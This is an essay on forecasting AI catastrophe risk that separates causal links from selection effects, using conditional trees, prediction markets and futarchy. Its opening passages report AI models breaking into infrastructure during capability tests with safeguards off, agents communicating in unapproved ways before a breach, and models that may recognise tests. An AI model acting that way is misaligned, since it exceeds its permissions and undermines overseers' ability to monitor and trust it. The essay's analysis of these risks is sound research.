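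Because the safeguards were off, the incidents are weaker evidence about products that people use every day. OpenAI found afterwards that using ChatGPT's normal software and instructions could reduce its models' tendency to break into infrastructure during these tests more than a hundredfold. A forecaster who applied the failure rate from the tests to ordinary use could therefore greatly overestimate the risk. But the tests are themselves risky, because developers run them on each powerful new model to find out what it can do, and so often have the fewest safeguards in place when they know least about the model.

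Investigators looked for warnings before the Hugging Face breach because the breach had happened, and almost any serious failure will have some in its past. Its history can therefore make the link between ignored warnings and later harm look stronger than it is. Suppose a company's staff dismiss 1,000 alerts in a year, and five of them lead to the year's only five breaches. Only 0.5% of dismissed alerts then lead to a breach, even though every breach follows one. The alert of 27 June was probably more serious than most, since staff had already traced it to agents communicating in a way nobody had approved. To estimate how dangerous it is to dismiss such an alert, a forecaster would need to know how many similar ones OpenAI dismissed without harm resulting.

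Companies that do not review their tests or do not publish what they find are missing from the record, so a developer with no reported incidents may be careful or may not have looked. Anthropic would have seemed safer in early July than in August, although all of its models' break-ins had already happened by early July.

The six break-ins in the 141,006 runs Anthropic reviewed amount to about one per 23,500 runs. But four of the six came from the same test and affected the same organisation, so there were only three separate incidents. If Anthropic reviewed another 141,006 similar runs and the underlying rate had not changed, it would have about a 20% chance of finding no more than one incident. A drop from three to one would therefore be weak evidence that its repairs had worked.

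The new test that recreates the faulty environment could provide better evidence, because Anthropic can run it many times on each new model and count every result, including those where the model stops before doing harm. The results could still be misleading if newer models become better at recognising tests.

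## When a selected correlation is mistaken for a causal link

A forecaster who only wants the total probability of a disaster doesn't need to know why its steps are correlated, as long as each conditional probability is right. The reason matters to anyone who uses the estimate to choose a policy, because a policy intervenes on a step directly. It also matters to anyone who applies a correlation from one set of worlds to another.

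### If an accident supplied the technology

In the earlier example of easy technology and racing, developers deploy their AI carelessly 80% of the time if they race and 20% of the time if they don't. They build the AI in 500 of the 1,000 worlds, and in those worlds careless deployment is 62% likely.

Suppose instead that an outside accident, such as a leaked design, gives developers the AI in all 1,000 worlds and changes nothing else. They race in half of these worlds, so careless deployment is 50% likely. The other 12 percentage points come from selection, since building the AI doesn't make any developer more careless.

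The figure falls because the accident brings in the 500 worlds where developers would have failed by themselves. They race in only 30% of those worlds and would deploy carelessly in 38%. If x is the probability of B in the worlds where A happens only because somebody brings it about, then

P(B|do(A)) = P(A) × P(B|A) + (1 − P(A)) × x

which here is 0.5 × 62% + 0.5 × 38% = 50%.

A forecaster can estimate x directly by imagining the worlds where the step would have failed and asking what would follow if the step happened anyway. The formula also limits the error from reading P(B|A) causally. If A happens in 95% of worlds, P(B|A) and P(B|do(A)) can't differ by more than five percentage points, whatever x is.

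The 62% figure is still right for the chain, but it may not apply to a country that steals finished AI, because that country didn't have to overcome the obstacles that made racing so common among the builders.

Here is what several policies or accidents would do in this model, if each had only the effect named:

| Change | Worlds with the AI | Share of those with careless deployment | Worlds with careless deployment |
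|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 62% | 310 |
| A leak gives every world the AI | 1,000 | 50% | 500 |
| Research makes the technology easy everywhere | 700 | 59% | 410 |
| Chip restrictions make it hard everywhere | 300 | 70% | 210 |
| A treaty ends all racing | 300 | 20% | 60 |

Judging these changes by the conditional probabilities alone would get some of them backwards. Chip restrictions prevent about a third of careless deployments, but they prevent a larger fraction of careful ones, so the share of deployments that are careless rises from 62% to 70%. That rise might be mistaken for evidence that hard technology makes developers careless. The leak lowers the share but makes careless deployment much more common.

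### Conditional trees

Researchers have asked people for conditional probabilities about AI without asking whether the links were causal. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) wanted to find the events from which forecasters would learn most about whether AI will cause human extinction (defined as a population below 5,000) by 2100.

The researchers interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, and turned their suggested events into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each question. The researchers then chose some of the questions for longer surveys of the same eight superforecasters and 11 experts. For each event, respondents gave the probability that it would happen and the probability of extinction if it did.

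The two groups started far apart, with an average probability of extinction of 0.25% among the superforecasters and 17% among the experts. These are the average factors by which each group multiplied its probability on assuming that an event had happened:

| Event | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030, AI systems keep many people from voting, travelling, or using money or the internet | 13.4 | 1.9 |
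| By 2030, experts think extinction-level pathogens will soon be cheap and feasible | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| By 2050, AI kills over a million people and the response doesn't reduce the danger | 23.2 | not asked |
| By 2050, developers shut down an expensive AI system that sought power | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| By 2070, AI spending is high, alignment is hard and politicians pay little attention | 1.3 | 4.2 |
| By 2070, no aligned AGI exists | 0.8 | 1.5 |

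The averages are fragile because each is based on four to eight people. The 13.4 depends almost entirely on one superforecaster, who went from 0.1% to 10%. The other seven hardly changed their probabilities on average.

That one superforecaster gave the event a 0.5% chance and extinction a 10% chance if it happens. Together these give a 0.05% chance of both, so half of their total extinction risk lies in cases where the event happens. Preventing the event would halve the risk only if the event itself causes extinction. If it is mainly a sign that governments are willing to hand control to AI, a law against using AI to run elections or freeze bank accounts might leave most of the danger in place.

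The last row has a similar problem. The lack of aligned AGI made superforecasters less worried, and McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the forecasters may have inferred that there was no AGI at all. An invented example shows how this could produce the 0.8. Suppose 66 of 100 worlds have aligned AGI by 2070 and an extinction risk of 0.27%, 30 have no AGI and a risk of 0.1%, and four have only unaligned AGI and a risk of 1%. The overall risk is 0.25%, but the risk in the 34 worlds without aligned AGI is 0.21%, about 0.8 times the overall risk.

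A politician who mistook that 0.8 for a causal effect might conclude that blocking alignment research would protect people. But if blocking it made the 66 aligned systems unaligned, the overall risk would rise to 0.73%. The experts' factor of 1.5 may mean they thought a world without aligned AGI was more likely to have unaligned AGI.

If McCaslin and colleagues' explanation is right, the superforecasters treated this condition as evidence about what kind of world they were in, as the question required. But this explanation covers only eight people's answers to one question. The researchers didn't limit the trees to causal links or ask respondents whether they had causes in mind, so we can't tell from their data how often forecasters or readers confuse the two. They also warn that nobody knows how accurate people's conditional forecasts are. Many of their respondents at first gave answers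 implying that extinction and a particular event both happening was more likely than extinction overall, which is impossible.

Shared causes also make it wrong to multiply the factors in the table. Seven superforecasters later considered all 16 combinations of the first four events. Their combined estimate was that the risk would be 10.7 times as high if all four happened and 0.3 times as high if none did. Multiplying the four separate factors would give about 1,400, turning a risk of 0.25% into more than 300%. Some of the gap comes from averaging, because a single extreme answer can dominate an average of individual ratios. But the events also overlap as evidence. If AI systems have already stopped many people from voting, a forecaster would be less surprised to see AI systems kill a million people later, and so would learn less from it.

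Anyone can now forecast on four of these links at Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), a series of questions on a public forecasting site. Each link is a conditional pair, which gives the probability of extinction if the event happens and the probability if it doesn't. The difference between the two is the effect of the event only if the worlds where it happens are otherwise like the worlds where it doesn't.

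### Betting on conditions

A conditional prediction market lets people bet on an outcome and refunds their bets unless some condition comes true. In 2022, one such market, which used internet points instead of money, gave an 18% chance that somebody would launch a nuclear weapon in combat that year if NATO declared a no-fly zone in Ukraine. Prices in related markets implied a 5.4% chance if NATO didn't.

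In *Prediction market does not imply causation*, the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight thought the obvious explanation, that NATO and Russian planes might clash and the conflict might escalate, was probably right. But Dynomight pointed out that the same prices could arise if a no-fly zone had no effect on the risk. Declaring one might reveal that NATO's leaders were aggressive, and aggressive leaders might also send tanks. An earlier post, *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, had made the general argument using a presidential election.

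The economist Robin Hanson has long proposed using these markets to make decisions, a system he calls futarchy. His slides *Conditional Markets* compare the probability of war if the United States moves troops with the probability if it doesn't, and label the comparison as advice on the decision. They also list "decision selection bias" as a potential problem.

A second post by Dynomight, *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, complains that everyone acts as if such prices revealed causes. This is only an impression, but the post has a good example of how sensible bettors can produce misleading prices. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B always lands on the same side, and there is a 59% chance that side is heads. People can buy contracts on each coin that pay $1 for heads. When trading ends, somebody flips the coin with the higher price, and everyone who bet on the other coin gets a refund.

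Coin A is slightly better, but bettors should pay more for coin B if they expect to learn which kind it is before trading ends. If it always lands heads, its price will rise, somebody will flip it, and the contract will pay $1. If it always lands tails, its price will collapse and they will get their money back. The refund removes the cases where the coin is bad, so bettors can't lose money and the contract is worth almost $1, even though coin B has only a 59% chance of heads.

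Bolton Bailey, a user of the prediction site Manifold, tried this with real bettors and revealed coin B's nature a day before trading ended. According to Dynomight, bettors bid coin B's price far above coin A's before the reveal, but the closing prices were correct.

Dynomight then described a version in which the closing prices could be wrong too. Each day there is a 1 in 30 chance that trading ends at once and a 1 in 30 chance that somebody reveals coin B's nature. It is equally likely that trading ends before the reveal or after it. If p is a fair price for coin B before the reveal, then

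p = 0.5 × 0.59 + 0.5 × (0.59 + 0.41 × p)

which gives about 74 cents. If trading ended then, the market would choose coin B over coin A, and so would choose the worse coin.

In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson agrees that prices in both versions would be badly biased. He replies that the bias arises only if people set prices, new information then appears, and someone uses that information to decide. He thinks organisations can avoid this by announcing decisions just before they make them and letting insiders trade. If they don't know when they will decide, they can add "wait" as an option and hold a new market each time they might decide.

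In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson gives an example where the bias makes a board keep a chief executive it should fire. The board knows what the company would be worth either way, but the bettors don't. Their price for the company if the executive stays mainly reflects the cases where staying is better, so it can look too high. He designed the example as a worst case and expects such errors to be rare.

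His remedies may work for a company or a government choosing between two policies, but they don't help much with step-by-step estimates of AI risk. Someone in 2026 who estimates the risk given that AGI arrives by 2043 is like a trader in a market conditional on that arrival. Over the following 17 years, the difficulty of the technology, the amount of competition and the politics of the time will determine whether AGI arrives by then. Nobody can hold the market just before this is settled, or let insiders who know all these things trade in it.

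### Deciding at random

Dynomight's preferred remedy is to randomise occasional decisions. Before each decision, you roll a 20-sided die. If it lands on 20, the bets stand and you decide by flipping a coin. Otherwise, everyone gets a refund and you decide however you like, using the market's prices as a guide. The prices therefore predict what will happen after a coin flip, which has no common cause with the outcome. You would act against your own judgement only one time in 40.

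Hanson made a similar suggestion in 2006, which involved rolling two dice and flipping a coin after a double one. He later proposed randomly rejecting about 5% of the changes an organisation would otherwise accept, because randomly leaving things as they are usually costs less than randomly changing them. He says this would give good estimates of what happens without a change, but could leave estimates of what happens with one biased.

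A reader commenting on Hanson's post asks whether bets would need to depend on the rejection being random. They probably would. If an organisation rejects 100 proposals because they look bad and five good ones at random, a market on "proposal rejected" is mostly about the bad ones.

There is a little evidence about how well markets predict the results of experiments of this kind. *0.836 Bits of Evidence In Favor of Futarchy* scored markets on two randomised self-experiments by its author, one with a time-management technique and one with vitamin D. The author calls the analysis very bad statistical practice, and two results are almost no evidence about markets on national policy.

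An AI company could randomly choose which of its internal projects get a second safety review, then compare the projects to estimate the review's effect. This method can't be used for every decision. Nobody can randomize whether the world builds AGI, and Dynomight gives a NATO no-fly zone as an example of a decision that shouldn't be made at random.

### Checking a link without an experiment

A forecaster who can't run a randomised experiment still has several ways to test whether a link is causal. The easiest is to ask how the earlier step came true, and whether the later step's probability would change if the earlier one had come true another way. In the model at the start of this section, developers deploy the AI carelessly 62% of the time if they built it themselves and 50% of the time if they got it by accident.

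A forecaster can also hold the shared causes fixed. If we already know that developers are racing, learning that they built the AI without help leaves the chance of careless deployment at 80%, so racing accounts for the whole link. Dynomight dislikes this method because it is usually hard to hold fixed everything that influences both steps and nothing that results from them. For example, holding fixed whether the public is angry at AI companies could create a new correlation if both racing and careless deployment cause anger.

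It also helps to test a later claim that the earlier step couldn't affect, which epidemiologists call a negative control. Suppose that 60% of racing developers will neglect fire safety at their offices next year, compared with 20% of the others. Across all worlds the figure is 40%, but in worlds where developers build the AI it is 48%. Building the AI doesn't make developers neglect fire safety, so the extra eight points must come from a different mix of worlds. Racing makes a 40-point difference to fire safety, so the share of worlds with racing must be 8/40, or 20 percentage points, higher. Racing makes a 60-point difference to careless deployment, so selection accounts for 20% of 60, or 12 points, of the 62%.

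Estimating the chain in another order can reveal a different mistake, under-updating. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance that the AI is built and a 50% chance that it is then deployed carelessly, for a product of 25%. They could then start with the 500 worlds in 1,000 whose developers are inclined to be careless and estimate how often those developers build the AI. If they answer 62%, because careless developers are often racing, the product is 31%. The two products should match, so at least one of the estimates is wrong. The test can't show whether a link is causal, because correct probabilities give the same product in either order.

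Finally, a forecaster can ask how strong a hidden factor would have to be to explain the link. In *Bounding Bias Due to Selection*, Smith and VanderWeele (2019) do this for medical studies that cover only part of a population. They show that simple formulas can set an upper limit on the bias, based on how strongly the unmeasured factors behind it are related to the measured variables.

Suppose B is R times as likely when A happens as when it doesn't, but A has no effect on B. If the difference is due to a hidden common cause that is either present or absent, that cause must be at least R times as likely to be present when A happens as when it doesn't, and it must make B at least R times as likely. In the no-fly zone market, R was 18/5.4, or 3.3. Aggressive leaders could explain the whole difference if they were present in, say, 90% of the worlds with a no-fly zone and 10% of those without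 one, and if they made a nuclear launch about five times as likely. A common cause that strong is possible, so NATO couldn't learn from the prices alone what a no-fly zone would do.

### Incentives and careless deployment

Strong incentives to build AI probably do make developers more willing to deploy a system they have doubts about. But fierce competition could cause both the incentives and the carelessness. In this invented example, competition is fierce in half of 1,000 worlds:

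| Competition | Incentives | Worlds | Chance of careless deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fierce | Strong | 450 | 60% |
| Fierce | Weak | 50 | 50% |
| Mild | Strong | 250 | 30% |
| Mild | Weak | 250 | 20% |

Developers are careless in 49% of the worlds with strong incentives and 25% of those with weak ones, a gap of 24 points. Holding competition fixed shrinks the gap to 10 points. A tax that made incentives weak everywhere, and changed nothing else, would therefore lower careless deployment from 42% of all worlds to 35%, not to the 25% found in worlds that already have weak incentives. Making competition mild everywhere would lower it to 25%, even though half of the worlds would still have strong incentives.

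The effect of stronger incentives also depends on how they are strengthened. For example, a government could offer a large prize for AI that passes demanding safety tests, which might make developers more careful. To look for a shared cause, the forecaster could ask whether drug companies in the worlds with strong AI incentives would also rush their products. If so, the forecaster is probably picturing a world with fierce competition or weak regulators in general.

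Carlsmith's figures also allow a wide range of causal effects of incentives on his alignment premise. Suppose a tax removed all strong incentives. If the whole gap between his 40% for worlds with strong incentives and the implied 15% for worlds without them were causal, the probability of the premise would fall from 35% to 15%. If the gap came entirely from selection, the probability would stay at 35%. To narrow this range, a forecaster has to estimate how often the premise would still hold after the tax in worlds that had strong incentives before it.

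### Hard alignment and harmful failures

The link between Carlsmith's third and fourth premises is harder to explain away. He gave a 65% chance of a trillion dollars of damage if building an aligned system is much harder than building a flawed but attractive one. If we again guess that the chance is 5% in the other worlds with strong incentives, the damage is 13 times as likely when alignment is hard.

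Haste could be a common cause, because when developers hurry, researchers have less time to make alignment easier and companies may deploy systems too soon. But for haste to explain the whole link, it would have to make the damage at least 13 times as likely. And even if developers hurried in every world where alignment is hard, they could hurry in at most one in 13 of the others. That is difficult to believe, since companies also hurry when alignment is easy.

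If misaligned systems caused a trillion dollars of damage in 20% of the other worlds instead of 5%, the ratio would be only 3.25, and a common cause would be a more plausible explanation. But a causal link also has an obvious mechanism, because systems with objectives that people can't control are more likely to do things people don't want.

The reason alignment is hard could still change the estimate. Developers may know the danger and hold back if the problem is intrinsically hard and researchers have worked on it for decades, but they may not if it is hard because nobody had time to work on it. As a control, forecasters could ask whether assuming that alignment is hard also makes them expect more damage from burst dams or bridge collapses. If so, they may be picturing a society that neglects safety in general, and should attribute part of the 65% to that neglect.

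### Early arrival and catastrophe

Selection could plausibly account for much of the link between early arrival and catastrophe. In the earlier example of racing and cautious worlds, the risk was 35% if AGI came early and 17% if it came late, a ratio of 2.1. Racing was 2.25 times as common in the early worlds. To explain the whole gap, it would have had to make a catastrophe about 18 times as likely, but it only doubled or tripled the risk. Racing accounted for eight of the 18 percentage points, and early arrival itself caused the other ten. A forecaster who saw only the two averages couldn't have known how much each contributed.

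Holding racing fixed would reveal the ten points. Asking what caused the delay would help too, because a fire at a chip factory delays AGI without making anyone more cautious. Hanson has suggested a similar method for elections, using a market that counts only if the vote is nearly tied, so that the winner is close to random. A forecaster could likewise imagine two worlds that were identical until a few months before AGI, when an earthquake shut the main chip factory in one of them. This isn't quite the same as a ten-year delay, and the earthquake might also prompt governments to fight over the remaining chips.

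A good control for this link is hard to find because powerful AI could affect almost anything that happens after it arrives. The forecaster needs a claim about events that AGI would not have had time to influence. For example, if early arrival makes the forecaster expect countries to have broken more of their existing arms treaties in the year before AGI, the forecaster probably thinks of worlds where AGI arrives early as less cooperative. But fear of approaching AGI could also lead countries to break treaties.

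Reversing the order is a useful check on the numbers. In the example, AGI arrives early in 40% of worlds, and 24% of all worlds have a catastrophe. If the risk after early arrival is 35%, then 14% of all worlds have both early AGI and a catastrophe. AGI must therefore have arrived early in 58% of the worlds with a catastrophe (14% divided by 24%). A forecaster who finds 58% too high should change one of the other figures.

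### Correcting too far

People who have learned about selection effects can make the opposite mistakes, for example by assuming that a link partly due to selection has no causal part. Dynomight mentions that people with high vitamin D levels are only about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels. They are also richer, thinner and less likely to smoke. Randomised trials suggest that taking vitamin D reduces the risk of death only a little, if at all, but Dynomight still takes it. In the incentives example, someone who dismissed the whole 24-point gap would reject a tax that prevents one in six careless deployments.

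Another mistake is to adjust a probability for selection when it is already conditional on the earlier steps. Suppose a forecaster correctly estimates a 62% chance of careless deployment given that developers build the AI. They then read that worlds where developers build it have more racing than usual, and raise the estimate to 70%. They have now counted the extra racing twice. A reader can make the same mistake by raising Carlsmith's later probabilities without checking how much he had already allowed for the earlier premises.

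Forecasters can also update too far after one surprising step. In the first example of reweighting, passing a single stage raised the chance of passing the next from 50% to 82%. That required favourable worlds to be as common as unfavourable ones. Suppose instead that only 5% of worlds are favourable, with the same 90% and 10% chances of passing each stage:

| Stages passed | Share of favourable worlds | Chance of passing the next stage |
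|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 14% |
| 1 | 32% | 36% |
| 2 | 81% | 75% |
| 3 | 97% | 88% |

After one success, two-thirds of the remaining worlds are unfavourable ones where the success was luck, so a forecaster who jumped to 90% would be badly overconfident. Soares argued that once the first one or two surprising premises have come true, the later probabilities should be much closer to 100%. In this example, his claim is fair after two successes but much too strong after one.

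The forecaster may also be wrong about how different the worlds are. If the chance of passing each stage were 15% in favourable worlds and 10% in unfavourable ones, three successes in a row would raise the chance of a fourth only from 10.3% to 10.8%. A surprising success is strong evidence about the next stage only if someone can describe a feature of the world that would have made the success much more likely and would also make the next stage more likely.
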